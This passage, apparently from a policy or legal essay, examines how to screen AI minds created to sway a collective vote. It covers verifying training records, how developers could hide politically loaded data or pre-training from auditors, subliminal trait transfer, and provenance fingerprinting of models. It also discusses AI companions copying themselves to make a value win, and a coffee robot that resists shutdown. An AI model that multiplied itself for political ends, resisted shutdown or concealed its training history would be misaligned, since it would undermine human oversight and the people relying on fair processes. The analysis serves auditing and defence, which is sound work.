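In the worked chain, the manager told the system only to meet the grant terms. The system installed V to meet those terms, and the reason for the terms leads back to the founder. The screener can follow these reasons even though only the founder knew them all. If the manager had asked only for popular companions, and the system had found that customers liked V, the same search would end at the customers' tastes. The system would have intended the companions to hold V, but nobody would have intended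 V to win.

The coffee robot shows why an AI system's aims should not all be attributed to its owner. Someone who asks a robot for coffee has not asked it to resist being switched off. The owner may have to pay for any damage, as employers often pay for wrongs their employees commit at work, but this liability does not show what the owner wanted. In CoinRun, a stronger example, the developers wanted an agent that collected coins and got one that ran to the end of the level. Anyone who inferred the developers' aim from the agent's would have been wrong.

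An AI system might also come to want V to prevail and make minds to bring that about, without any human wanting it. A screener would not then need to find a human principal, because the creator can be an AI system, and its purpose can fail the test as a founder's would. Otherwise the rule would not cover an AI's own political project, even though it covers a human's.

The screener should also check why someone chose a particular system. If the founder picked the studio because its AI was known to produce minds that hold V, the founder used that tendency for their own purpose, even though nobody instructed the AI about V.

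### Minds that make more minds

An admitted mind can create other minds. Suppose the base admits 1,000 companions that hold V, because their maker had no political aim and they barely change the total. Each then makes one copy of itself a month, and so does each copy. They number 32,000 after five months, when V has 49.6%, and 64,000 after six, when V has 51.1%. No one has built a large batch, and every new mind has a creator who was already a member.

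Under a purpose test, the screener would have to ask why each companion made its copies. The copies pass if the companions made them to share a growing workload, and fail if they made them to help V. In the second case, the companions are doing what some human movements ask of their members, and a rule that exempts ordinary human parents would treat the companions more harshly than those parents. The companions' original maker may also be responsible. A maker who gave 1,000 minds a strong wish to multiply, expecting their numbers to grow, planned the later generations too. The end-result version of the step-transaction doctrine would treat those generations as part of that plan, even if each copy later sincerely wanted copies of its own.

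If a test covers only the immediate creator's purpose, a manipulator whose first generation of minds is excluded could wait for them to create minds that pass. Suppose the 1,000 companions fail the test, and one of them, wanting company and with no thought of V, creates a new mind that happens to hold V. The test would admit the new mind because its immediate creator's purpose was innocent. Tracing purposes back through every generation would prevent this, but would penalise a mind for what an ancestor's maker wanted, perhaps thousands of copies earlier.

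Punishing the companions may not deter them. Bostrom and Shulman note that minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a collective goal would not fear personal punishment, so sanctions might have to target the group's goals or the creators of such minds. When the creators are earlier copies with the same goals, sanctioning them has the same weakness. Bostrom and Shulman also suggest that reproductive freedom needs to be adapted for AI systems, and that closely related instances may share rights and responsibilities.

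One form of sharing would remove the incentive to make copies without anyone having to establish why a copy was made. A mind that copied itself would divide its existing weight with the copy. The 64,000 companions would then have the weight of 1,000 between them, and V would stay at 48.1%. Parliament's 1696 rule that one house could give only one vote worked similarly. Dividing the weight becomes harder to defend as the copies diverge, as does counting the hospital's nurse copies once.

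It is harder still to apply when an admitted mind trains a successor with different data and partly different values. The successor may be a lightly altered copy, or it may differ from its creator as much as a child does from a parent. The screener has to find out how the successor was trained before deciding whether the two should share one vote.

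## Checking training records and data histories

The companion firm's directors may claim that their companions picked up V by accident from ordinary customer conversations. The firm's record of how it trained them should be the best test of that claim. A similar record would show how far a successor's training departed from that of the mind that created it. But the firm keeps the record itself and has a motive to leave out data that would undermine its claim, such as a collection of political essays. A screener therefore needs a way to check the record against the companions' weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model behaves.

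Researchers developed the existing methods to enforce rules on AI development, settle ownership disputes and check the work of hired trainers. The methods fit companions better than the legal tests do, since a companion of this kind would be a trained model. They fit emulations less well because an emulation comes from a brain scan, not a training run. The same cryptographic tools could still protect a record of the scan and later edits.

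### What a training transcript contains

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes a training transcript as containing the settings needed to repeat the run, the training data in the order it was used, and a series of saved intermediate states of the model, called checkpoints. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, also ask for the training code. The checkpoints divide the run into segments, which a verifier can examine one at a time.

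To re-run training from a checkpoint, an auditor needs more than the weights. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a system for auditing hired trainers, also saves the running averages that guide each update, the position in the training schedule, the state of the random-number generator and the place reached in the data. If any of these is missing, an honest re-run can diverge from the original.

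If the 100,000 companions are copies of one trained model, a single transcript covers them all. It can show where their values came from and roughly when they got them, but the screener would need production records to find out how many copies the firm made.

### The proof-of-training-data problem

Choi and colleagues define the problem as one between a prover, who has trained a model on a dataset *D*\* and obtained final weights *W*\*, and a verifier, who wants to know which data produced those weights. A dishonest prover will name a different dataset *D*, but only if it expects the lie to go undetected.

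A valid protocol must accept an honest transcript with probability at least 1 − δ₁ and reject a false one with probability at least 1 − δ₂, whatever feasible method the prover used to construct it. Both δ₁ and δ₂ should be far below one half. For a screener, δ₁ is the maximum risk of wrongly accusing an honest developer of falsifying its record, and δ₂ is the maximum risk of believing a dishonest one.

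The protocol must therefore show that the checkpoints came from training on the stated data, which Choi and colleagues call faithfulness. It must also show uniqueness, meaning that the prover can't find a second dataset on which honest training would produce the same final weights. Without uniqueness, the companion firm could present an innocuous dataset and a training history that passed every re-run.

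In proof of learning, an older and easier problem, a developer wants to prove that it trained a model itself, and the likely cheat is trying to avoid the cost of training. By contrast, a developer hiding data has already paid for the training and may be willing to spend more than the original cost on a false record. A political movement might well spend that much if control of a very powerful AI is at stake.

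Choi and colleagues offer practical tests, not a provably correct protocol. They accept that any check that uses much less compute than the original training will almost certainly miss a transcript that is false about only a few data items.

### How a check works

Before training starts, the firm runs its data through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short value, and publishes that value. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different value, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same value. The published value therefore commits the firm to its data without revealing them.

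*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020), a proposal from Germany's federal office for information security, arranges these values in a hash tree. The trainer hashes each item, hashes the results together in groups, and repeats this until one root value remains, which it signs. To prove later that an item was in the tree, the trainer reveals the item and the neighbouring hashes on the way to the root. For a million items hashed in pairs, that means revealing about 20 hashes.

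Choi and colleagues also use the hash of the data to fix the model's random starting weights and the order of the data. If the firm changed a single bit in one essay, both would change. This makes it very hard to invent a convenient history for a finished model.

During training, the firm commits to its checkpoints as well. Under *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking that researchers really ran the training they report, the trainer publishes a root value after each full pass through the data. The verifier chooses which segments to re-run only after that, using randomness that did not exist when the trainer made the commitment. Berghoff explains that the order matters because a trainer who knew the choice in advance could put every false entry somewhere else. In *SciCheck*, the trainer can delete the checkpoints the verifier did not choose, which helps because each checkpoint of a large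 model may take up terabytes, as Shavit notes.

The firm then has to disclose the chosen material. Choi and colleagues assume a verifier who is allowed to see everything and will keep it secret. The companion firm would probably object, since its data include trade secrets and its customers' private conversations. Shavit suggests using a computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The firm hands over only hashes at first, and later loads the real data into the cluster. The verifier learns whether the data match the hashes and whether the tests pass, without seeing the data.

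To re-run a segment, the verifier loads the checkpoint at its start, trains on the listed data and compares the result with the recorded checkpoint at its end. On ordinary hardware the two will differ slightly, because small rounding effects build up. Choi and colleagues therefore measure the difference relative to how far the segment moved the weights:

error = distance between the two end points / average distance of the two end points from the start

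If the error exceeds a set tolerance, the verifier can repeat the re-run to see whether noise could explain it. An error well outside the normal variation is strong evidence that the transcript is false, though it doesn't show what the firm was hiding.

### How many segments to re-run

If *k* of *N* segments are false and the verifier re-runs *s* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

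1 − C(*N* − *k*, *s*) / C(*N*, *s*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Suppose the firm's transcript has 1,000 segments and 10 are false. Re-running 100 finds at least one about 65% of the time, and re-running 300 does so about 97% of the time. The verifier can catch a widespread falsehood without repeating most of the training.

A single false segment is much harder to find. If one short segment gave the companions V, re-running 100 segments would find it only 10% of the time, and the verifier would have to re-run 950 for a 95% chance. Re-running later segments doesn't help because, as Xia and colleagues point out, a trainer can compute every later step correctly from a corrupted state. The companions would carry V through the rest of the run, and each later segment would still match its record.

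Developers often shape a model's manner and opinions in a short stage after its general training, so a screener should always re-run the last segments. Suppose a screener can check 100 of 1,000 segments, and uses 50 checks on the final 50 segments and the other 50 on a random sample of the rest. The screener will certainly catch a false segment among the final 50, but the chance of catching one elsewhere falls from 10%, if all 100 checks were random, to about 5%. A screener with enough resources should therefore re-run the final 50 in addition to 100 random checks.

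Counting segments can also understate the danger. Berghoff warns that a transcript may give the wrong number of training steps for a segment, and that the only way to check the number is to re-run that segment. One false segment in a thousand could therefore hide much more than a thousandth of the training.

Xia and colleagues tried to improve the choice of segments by favoring steps where the model's error or weights changed by an unusual amount. They set each sample size to give at least a 90% chance of choosing an altered step. To do this, they used the locations of the altered steps, which a screener would not know. When the trainer had secretly changed the learning rate (the size of each update), the targeted method cut the audit time by 49% in one setting and 67% in another. When the trainer had skipped updates, it took 38% longer, because the skipped steps did not look unusual. A screener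 who suspects a particular kind of change may gain from targeting, but random checks are safer when the suspicion is vague.

### What the 2023 experiments caught and missed

Choi and colleagues tested their methods on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters (adjustable weights), which they trained in 18 segments. They also used published checkpoints from Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters.

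Their least computationally demanding test relies on the fact that a model temporarily does unusually well on text it has just trained on. For each item, the verifier subtracts the model's error on that item from its average error on text that the trainer held back. The result should jump at the checkpoint just after the model trained on the item, then slowly fall. If it does not jump, the model probably did not train on that item at the point recorded in the transcript. Running such tests on 1% of the data takes about 1.3% as much computing as the original training, not counting any re-runs.

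These tests detected several kinds of simulated fraud. In one, the transcript switched halfway from one training run to another. The weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no sign of the earlier data. In another, the prover had calculated fake intermediate checkpoints, which lacked the usual jump for recent text. The tests also distinguished an honest segment from one that had skipped as little as 5% of its stated data.

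Added data matter more to a screener, because the companion firm would want to hide essays rather than exaggerate how many it had used. The researchers took single training segments and added either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% more data from a different source, computer code. The low-compute test detected neither addition, because a verifier can't test for text it doesn't know about. But the weights moved unusually far in those segments, and re-running the segments confirmed the mismatch.

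A modest amount of undeclared data in a few segments would have escaped detection, as would small weight changes that plant a hidden behaviour. The jump for recent text also seems to weaken near the end of training, which is where a developer is most likely to add V. The protocol doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. Nobody can commit to those attempts beforehand because they don't exist until the run is under way. If the companion firm rewarded its model for conversations that customers liked, the uniqueness protection would not apply to that part of the training.

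Shavit also notes that forged proofs have passed some of the checks proposed in this field.

### Exact replay since 2023

The tolerance in these comparisons may let a dishonest trainer pass off a small undeclared addition as hardware noise. More recent systems remove the noise, so an honest re-run reproduces every number exactly and any mismatch is evidence against the trainer.

*OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a language model that its developers call the first fully auditable open-source one. They released the whole pretraining dataset, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Anyone can re-run any step on ordinary equipment, including consumer graphics cards and Apple computers, and get the same result. But the main calculations ran several times slower than usual. Partly for that reason, the developers used less than about a tenth of the text used to train a comparable open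 model, and their model did worse on standard tests.

Xia and colleagues studied a less computationally demanding case, low-rank adaptation, a common form of fine-tuning in which a developer freezes a model's existing weights and trains a small set of additional ones. They ran 100 training steps on a 7-billion-parameter model and planted two false reports and a skipped update. Their auditor drew ten steps at random to re-run and rejected the record at step 35, where the trainer had reported no change in the weights but the re-run showed one. Training had taken about 363 seconds and the audit about 145, even though the auditor stopped at the first fault. Separate checks aimed at the other two faults caught both.

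On a smaller model, all 29 audits of an honest run passed and all nine audits of altered runs failed. In other tests, the researchers reproduced 2,100 steps exactly on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Recording a 7-billion-parameter run this way made training 13% to 50% slower, depending on text length. The auditor also needed the same software and type of chip as the trainer.

Exact replay would make it much harder for the companion firm to hide a few essays inside a segment that the screener re-runs. It would not detect essays hidden in segments the screener skips. These demonstrations also covered only a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or a complete run of a fairly small model.

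### Proofs, chips, signatures and data manifests

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. In principle, the companion firm could use one to prove that it had followed a stated training procedure on data it had committed to, without revealing customers' conversations. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that such a proof does not hide the training procedure, and that most early work dealt with simple models.

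The obstacle is the time it takes to produce a proof. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network. At that rate, proving a run of 18,000 steps, as in the GPT-2 experiment, would take about six months. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduces the work by proving only the updates to a small set of added weights, and it ties each update to a committed dataset.

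Liang and colleagues prove how a finished model scores on a test, rather than how it was trained. The trainer commits to the model, the auditor then chooses some test text, and the trainer proves the model's score on it. For the operations the researchers measured, the proof took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, and checking it took less than half a second. A screener could use such a proof to establish how strongly the companions favour V without seeing their weights, but not to establish how they came to favour it.

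A transcript describes only the run that the firm chose to disclose, and the firm may have carried out others. Hardware records address this weakness. In Shavit's design, software built into each AI chip hashes the weights in the chip's memory at random moments and stores or signs the result. The chip can also attest, or prove cryptographically, that it is running that software. The owner must later produce a transcript that accounts for every hash.

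Someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its protections, so inspectors would examine a random sample of chips for tampering. Shavit estimates that monitoring 10 million chips worldwide would take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. They would have a 90% chance of catching a training run of 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end.

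That is only a proposal, and it concerns very large training runs. Shavit excludes small-scale training and consumer hardware, partly because policing people's own computers would be unacceptable. A developer might need only a short fine-tuning run to give an existing model a political opinion. The chips could then hold good evidence about the companions' base model but none about the fine-tuning that added V.

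A signed model comes with a digital signature on the hash of its weights, so anyone can confirm that the holder of a particular key approved exactly those weights. This would help with the companions that strangers made from the studio's published model, because an unchanged copy has the same hash as the signed release. The signature doesn't show how the signer trained the model, and it no longer applies after any further training, which changes the hash.

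A data manifest records where a dataset came from. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, the manifest lists the data sources, the processing code and the eligibility rules, and ties them to the commitment. A provenance standard would specify which of these facts every developer must record. An auditor would still need to check whether the entries are true, since a commitment shows only that nobody has changed them since the firm committed to them. If the manifest calls a file "customer conversations", the auditor might ask some of those customers whether the conversations took place.

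| Tool | What a successful check establishes | Cost | Scale shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical tests with some re-runs | The transcript broadly fits the model | About 1.3% of training compute, plus re-runs | Up to 1 billion parameters |
| Exact replay | The re-run steps happened as recorded | Training 13–50% slower at 7 billion parameters, plus re-runs | Fine-tuning at up to 14 billion parameters |
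| Zero-knowledge proof of full training | Every step followed the stated procedure on committed data | About 15 minutes per step on VGG-11 | Small networks |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a score | A committed model gets a certain result on chosen text | 131 seconds at 13 billion parameters | Main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model |
| Attested hardware | A chip held certain weights at a certain time | New chip features and inspections | Design only |
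| Signed model | A key holder approved these exact weights | Very low | Any size |
| Data manifest | The developer's account of its data has not changed | Mainly record-keeping and outside audits | Any size |

For the companion firm, exact replay of the final training stage combined with an audited manifest looks like the most useful option available now. The replay covers the stage where V probably entered, and the manifest addresses who wrote the data.

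### Training that happened before the record began

A training transcript can be entirely accurate and still omit earlier training. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to supply training data, gives the example of a developer who trains a model on undisclosed data, trains it again on the trust's data, and reports only the second stage.

Choi and colleagues prevent this for a model trained from scratch by requiring the transcript to start from random weights that the verifier can recalculate. But most makers of companions would probably start from an existing base model, since that is much cheaper. Xia and colleagues have the client and trainer commit to a base model before fine-tuning. This stops the trainer from substituting a different one, but the audit doesn't cover how the base model was made.

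Suppose the founder who paid for the studio's companions privately trains a base model to hold V, then recommends it to the studio. The studio fine-tunes the model on harmless conversations and keeps a perfect record of the fine-tuning. The screener re-runs every segment and finds nothing wrong and no source for V.

The remedy is a chain of transcripts. The hash of the companions' starting weights should match the final hash in the base model's transcript, and so on back to a random start. The chain would also document what each mind came from, which a lineage test needs. *OPEN-1B* shows that a developer can supply such a record from the first step. If a base model's developer released only the weights, the chain stops there, and the screener has to decide how to treat the missing record.

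### Traits that pass through clean-looking data

A screener with the complete data may still not find V in it. In 2025 experiments, Cloud and colleagues showed that one language model can pass a preference to another through data that contain no reference to it, an effect called subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except properly formatted numbers, trained a "student" model on the remaining lists, and asked it for its favourite animal. The student sometimes chose cats, although the lists contained neither the instruction nor the word "cats". Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and for some animals in a smaller open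 model, Qwen2.5-7B.

Later researchers disagree about how robust this effect is. Nief and colleagues found that in open models it depended on the size of the add-on used in low-rank adaptation and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. In one case the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and 50.4% afterward, but in 12.9% when the researchers removed the standing instruction that had accompanied its training.

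Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, also found that the effect was usually absent when they trained all the weights. But they could produce it by adding penalties that limit how far training changes a model, and more data made it stronger. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that biasing the teacher in a different way made transfer more reliable and removed the need for low-rank adaptation. Students even became more likely to produce particular multi-word phrases. The effect therefore seems unreliable when it happens by chance, but less so when someone tries to produce it.

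Whether transfer from teacher to student requires a shared base model matters for lineage. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer without one. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise reports none between the OLMo and Qwen models for three animals. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student's accuracy at counting letters rose from about 27% to as much as 59.8% after it trained on a better teacher's answers to unrelated questions, but a student from another model family did not improve. However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found transfer between models that differed in starting weights, training text, size and architecture. A shared base model seems to make transfer easier, but a screener can't rule out transfer between models that don't share one.

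These experiments mostly concern favourite animals and similar traits, so the claim that a political value could pass in the same way is an inference. If it can, the companion firm's data might consist of number lists or polite answers about delivery times. Every hash would match and every segment would replay exactly, because the firm did train on those data. Berghoff likewise argues that when data have been deliberately poisoned, a check of the training shows which data the developer used but not whether they were clean.

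The manifest should also cover the models that wrote the training data, identifying each teacher model and its instructions so that the screener can examine the teacher for V. A lineage test may need this information too, because a student model can acquire a value from a teacher without inheriting any of its weights.

Tests of the data and the student model may also help. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured how much more likely a biased teacher was than a neutral one to choose each token (a word or part of a word). On average, five tokens in a sequence accounted for about 70% of the difference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies a trait acquired through subliminal learning from the changes to the student's weights, without the training data.

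### What an accurate record leaves out

Suppose none of these problems arises. The firm's chain of transcripts goes back to a random start, and every segment replays exactly. A person wrote every line of the data, and the last 50 segments contain 20,000 dialogues that argue for V. The screener then knows where V came from and can reject the directors' story about an accident.

The screener still doesn't know why the dialogues are there. A director may have added them to help V win, a marketing manager may have thought customers would like them, or an engineer may have believed V was true. All three could have used the same files and settings, which would make the transcripts identical, including their hashes. Shavit observes that training a model for social benefit requires the same hardware as training one for crime, and that at most the code and data differ, but in this case the code and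 data would also be the same.

The transcript does narrow the inquiry. A dated commitment shows that the firm had the dialogues by a certain day. The screener can compare that day with the day the count was announced, as with the production order, and knows which messages to read and whose approval to ask about.

But a developer can also choose a value without adding anything to the data. Suppose the firm trains 20 models on the same ordinary conversations, with a different random start each time. The models end up with slightly different opinions, and the firm copies the one that holds V most firmly. That model's transcript is complete and contains nothing political. Evidence of the choice would appear only in the firm's messages or in the records of the 19 unused models, so a screener who asks only for the companions' own history would miss it.

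## Testing a mind's ancestry from the mind itself

If the companion firm has lost its training record, or never kept one, a screener can still examine the companions. Training gives a model many small, unintended traits, and a model made from another usually keeps some of them. A fingerprint is a measurable trait of this kind that a model's descendants tend to keep and unrelated models tend to lack. Scholars trace the descent of old manuscripts in much the same way, by looking for shared copying errors.

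A screener's access to a model determines what they can measure. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. An investigator with full access can read the model's weights, one with partial access can see the probability the model assigns to each possible next token, and one with the least access can see only the text of the replies. A law could require the companion firm to hand over its model's weights, but a screener may be able to reach a companion on a stranger's private server only by talking to it.

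### Weights and internal activity

Two models trained from different random starts have weights that do not correspond number by number, even if the models behave alike. Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and usually changes them only a little, so the correspondence remains visible. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) lists several methods that use this. One calculates features of the weights that stay the same in a model's descendants. Another reconstructs whole family trees of fine-tuned models, and a third traces a model back to the random values its training started from. All of them detect inherited weights, so they cannot identify a model that contributed only training data.

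REEF, a related method, compares internal activity. An investigator gives both models the same texts, records the activity at one layer of each, and calculates whether texts that produce similar activity in one model also do so in the other. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, tested REEF on related and unrelated pairs of models. Because REEF only produces a score, they chose a cutoff from 281 other pairs. With that cutoff, it found 83% of the related pairs, and 89% of the pairs it labelled as related were correct. Its overall accuracy was 85%, while two methods that used only the models' replies reached 93%. Access to a model's internals therefore doesn't guarantee a better answer, although a different cutoff might have helped REEF.

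### A test based on training order

Language models memorize the texts they were trained on recently slightly better than earlier ones. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, name this effect after the palimpsest, a parchment that has been scraped and written on again but keeps traces of the older text. Some checks of a training transcript rely on the same effect. Because developers normally shuffle their data, the order of the texts is random, so finding faint traces of one model's training order in another model is evidence that the second descends from the first.

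Suppose the studio suspects that a rival's companions descend from its own model. It takes a sample of its training texts and notes when each one appeared in training. It then measures how probable the rival's model considers each text. Some texts are easier to predict than others, so the studio also measures their probability under a reference model that it knows to be unrelated. Finally, it calculates a rank correlation:

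ρ( log(probability under the rival's model / probability under the reference model), position in training )

If the rival's model descends from the studio's, it should tend to assign slightly higher probability to texts that came later in the studio's training. If the rival's model is independent of that training run, any correlation between the order of the texts and their probability is due to chance, even if the rival trained on exactly the same texts, provided it shuffled them itself.

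Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, the p-value was around 10⁻⁸ or lower. When they tested models from other families against the same training orders, every p-value was above 0.1, as it should have been. The test failed worst on small models that fine-tuning had made much worse at predicting ordinary text. The trace can also survive extensive further training. One model still gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰ after training on another 544 billion tokens.

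The test still works when a model returns only text, though less efficiently, because the studio can estimate probabilities from its answers. The test is much harder if the studio can only collect text that the companions have already written. One version then needs several hundred thousand tokens, far more than a few social media posts. Another needs only a few hundred, but the studio must retrain copies of its model on reshuffled data. In experiments on very small models, this version lost its power after modest fine-tuning.

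The researchers also found an error in a public record. According to its documentation, the widely used model Pythia-2.8B-deduped was trained on a dataset without duplicates. The test found no sign of that dataset's order, but it found strong evidence (a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰) of the order of the version with duplicates. A screener could check the companion firm's training record in the same way, without repeating the training.

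The main practical obstacle is that the test requires the suspected parent's training order, which few developers publish. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of only some texts, such as Wikipedia articles. The screener would also need to know that the order is genuine. A dishonest studio could measure which texts the rival's model assigns the highest probability, arrange the texts to match those probabilities, and claim to have trained on them in that order. A commitment to the order, published before the rival's model existed, would prevent this.

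### What a small p-value shows

A p-value of 10⁻⁸ means that, if the two were independent, a correlation at least this strong would occur about once in a hundred million tests. It is not the probability that the rival is innocent. The calculation assumes that the studio shuffled its data and that the reference model is unrelated.

Even when the screener can safely reject independence, more than one explanation remains. The rival's model may descend from the studio's, or both may descend from the same open base model. If the studio tested the rival's model against the order of that base model's training data, every descendant of the base would give a small p-value, including models whose makers had never heard of the studio.

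Separately trained models can also depend on the same order of training data. The Pythia models come in several sizes that share no weights, but their developers trained them on the same data in the same order. When Kuditipudi and colleagues tested four sizes against that order, the p-values ranged from about 10⁻²³ to 10⁻¹⁸⁴. All four models do depend on the order, so the results are correct, but a screener would be wrong to conclude from them that one model was a copy of another.

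The studio could get better evidence of the direction of descent by testing only against the order of its own fine-tuning data. It shuffled that data after the base model existed, so neither the base model nor other models made from it alone can depend on the shuffle. If the rival's companions do depend on it, something must have passed from the studio's training to the rival, perhaps through another model. The dates of both models and a commitment to the shuffle would then matter as much as the p-value.

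A p-value does not measure how closely two models are related, because it also shrinks when researchers use more texts. The correlations in these experiments were tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, and became statistically significant only because the researchers used so many texts. Larger models also tend to give smaller p-values because they memorise more.

### Comparing what models say

Without a training order, a screener has to compare behaviour. Qiu and colleagues start with a list of possible ancestors and measure how often each one chooses the same next token as the model under investigation, using about 100,000 unfinished sentences. They then test whether the closest candidate could have matched that well by chance if all the candidates were equally close, by repeatedly shuffling the scores among the candidates for each sentence. If the closest candidate stands out, they move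 it to a "provenance set" and repeat the test on the rest until no remaining candidate stands out.

With enough sentences, and under certain assumptions, the method guarantees that

Pr(the set contains every true ancestor on the list) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the risk of missing an ancestor that the screener is prepared to accept. Qiu and colleagues tested this on 455 models with up to about 3 billion parameters. With α at 5%, and two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the set contained both in 96% of cases and had an average of 2.1 members.

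The two ancestors in these tests were a parent and a grandparent in a chain of fine-tuning, not two models that someone had merged. The proof also assumes that the true ancestors are the closest candidates, which is not always true. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that Pythia-1.4B agreed slightly more with a model trained separately on nearly the same text (0.80) than with one of its own fine-tuned descendants (0.77). An earlier test based on such agreement would have given a p-value of about 10⁻⁵ for the two separately trained models, wrongly suggesting that they were related. A similar but unrelated model on the list of candidates may enter the provenance set before the real parent, and if the real parent is not on the list, the set cannot contain the right answer.

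Teachers who suspect cheating pay more attention to shared wrong answers than to shared right ones, and *STEMMA* applies the same principle. Its method, Stemma, starts with 3,000 multiple-choice questions from a standard test and keeps 40 that the suspected parent gets wrong consistently and confidently, and where an unrelated model rarely makes the same mistake. An investigator puts these questions to the suspected descendant, with the answer options in four orders, and counts how often it chooses the parent's wrong answer.

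The researchers tested Stemma on 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models, with the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of the unrelated pairs. It detected 86 of the 98 related pairs (87.8%). It did slightly better, at 93.5%, in a second test that varied the models' instructions and settings. But the benchmark counts two models as related whenever they belong to the same family, including siblings and pairs in which the supposed parent is really the child, so a high score doesn't show whether Stemma can tell which model came from the other.

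*STEMMA* also shows how much error rates depend on test conditions. Hu and colleagues developed a method that uses specially designed prompts to reveal a base model's slight preferences between random pairs of words. They reported high detection rates with almost no false positives on about 700 modified versions of five base models. On the Stemma benchmark, the same method detected only 7.1% of related pairs at the 1% threshold. Much of the difficulty for older methods seems to come from prompt format, because investigators recorded some fingerprints with plain text but prompted most suspect models in a chat format. When every model received plain text, one older method ranked related pairs above unrelated ones better than Stemma did, though Stemma still detected more pairs at the 1% threshold.

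Wu and colleagues use simpler questions. They give a model 250 unfinished statements, such as "The capital of Burkina Faso is", and record its 20 most probable next tokens for each. To compare two models, they divide the number of tokens that appear on both lists by the number that appear on either, and average the result over all 250 statements. A score of 1 means the lists are identical.

In a group of 32 models, those with no documented relationship scored 0.22 on average, and fine-tuned models scored 0.39 with their bases. But three models that shared training data and no weights scored 0.48 with one another. A shared developer or design does not fully explain this, because models from other organisations trained on the same data, including some with a different architecture, also scored well above unrelated ones. The method therefore detects shared training data about as readily as shared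 descent.

Wu and colleagues then tried to find the parents of five models that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had made by distillation, training other developers' base models on text generated by its own, much larger model. Among 33 candidates, the true base ranked first for one model and second for the other four. The candidates ranked above it were close relatives, such as a chat version of the same base. When the researchers removed the true base from the list, a model from the same developer still ranked first every time. A screener could use this method to narrow down which base models to investigate, but not to identify the parent.

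### Copies, fine-tunes, merges and students

How well these methods work depends on how someone made the new mind.

| How the mind was made | Evidence from weights | Evidence from outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | The hashes match | The replies match under the same settings |
| Compressed copy | Most of the structure remains | Scores of 0.82 to 0.92 with the original on Wu and colleagues' scale |
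| Fine-tuning | Usually a clear correspondence | Strong results in all but six of more than 40 cases for the training-order test |
| Merging | Often shows the base the parents share | Tests look for the family, not each parent's contribution |
| Distillation | Shows the student's own base, if it had one | The base was in the top two in all five cases, but the teacher is hard to find |

Developers often merge models by averaging their weights, which works best when the parents share a base. Suppose somebody averages one of the V-holding companions with the hospital's digital nurse, and both come from the same open model. A test may easily identify the open model, but the screener wants to know how much the companion contributed. Kuditipudi and colleagues included averaged models in their tests, and the Stemma benchmark has one merged model in each family. Those results are encouraging for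 identifying a merged model's family, but they do not show how much each parent contributed.

Distillation is a bigger problem for a screener, because the student inherits none of the teacher's weights. Wu and colleagues looked for traces of the teacher by comparing 13 models with DeepSeek-V3, which they treat as the teacher of the five distilled models. A student built on a Llama model gave the same first token as the teacher on 79% of the statements, compared with 69% for a Llama model without that training, which suggests that distillation left a trace. But two Qwen3 models that were not students agreed with the teacher on 86% of the statements, so a screener using this method to look for students would have picked the wrong models.

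The distilled models in the Stemma benchmark do not fill this gap. They started from the weights of their family's base model, so a test can place them in that family without identifying the teacher. If a movement trains a new model from scratch on the conversations of a V-holding companion, a data manifest would probably be more useful than any of these fingerprints.

Anyone who wants to hide a mind's ancestry can weaken its fingerprints, and most published error rates come from tests on models that nobody had altered in this way.

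### A dispute over a model's origin

Qiu and colleagues mention reports that some supposedly independent models may be fine-tuned versions of existing ones. One dispute of this kind began in May 2024, when a small team that included Stanford students released Llama3-V, a model that could answer questions about images. The team presented it as their own work, built on Meta's Llama 3. Critics soon pointed out that its structure and code closely matched those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest.

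The Chinese developers also pointed out that Llama3-V, like their own model, could read ancient characters from a collection of bamboo slips at Tsinghua. Their model could do this because they had scanned and labelled the slips themselves, and they had not released those data. Llama3-V's developers at first replied that they had used only the other model's tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens, and that they had begun their work before that model's release. Within days, two of them publicly apologised, and the team withdrew Llama3-V.

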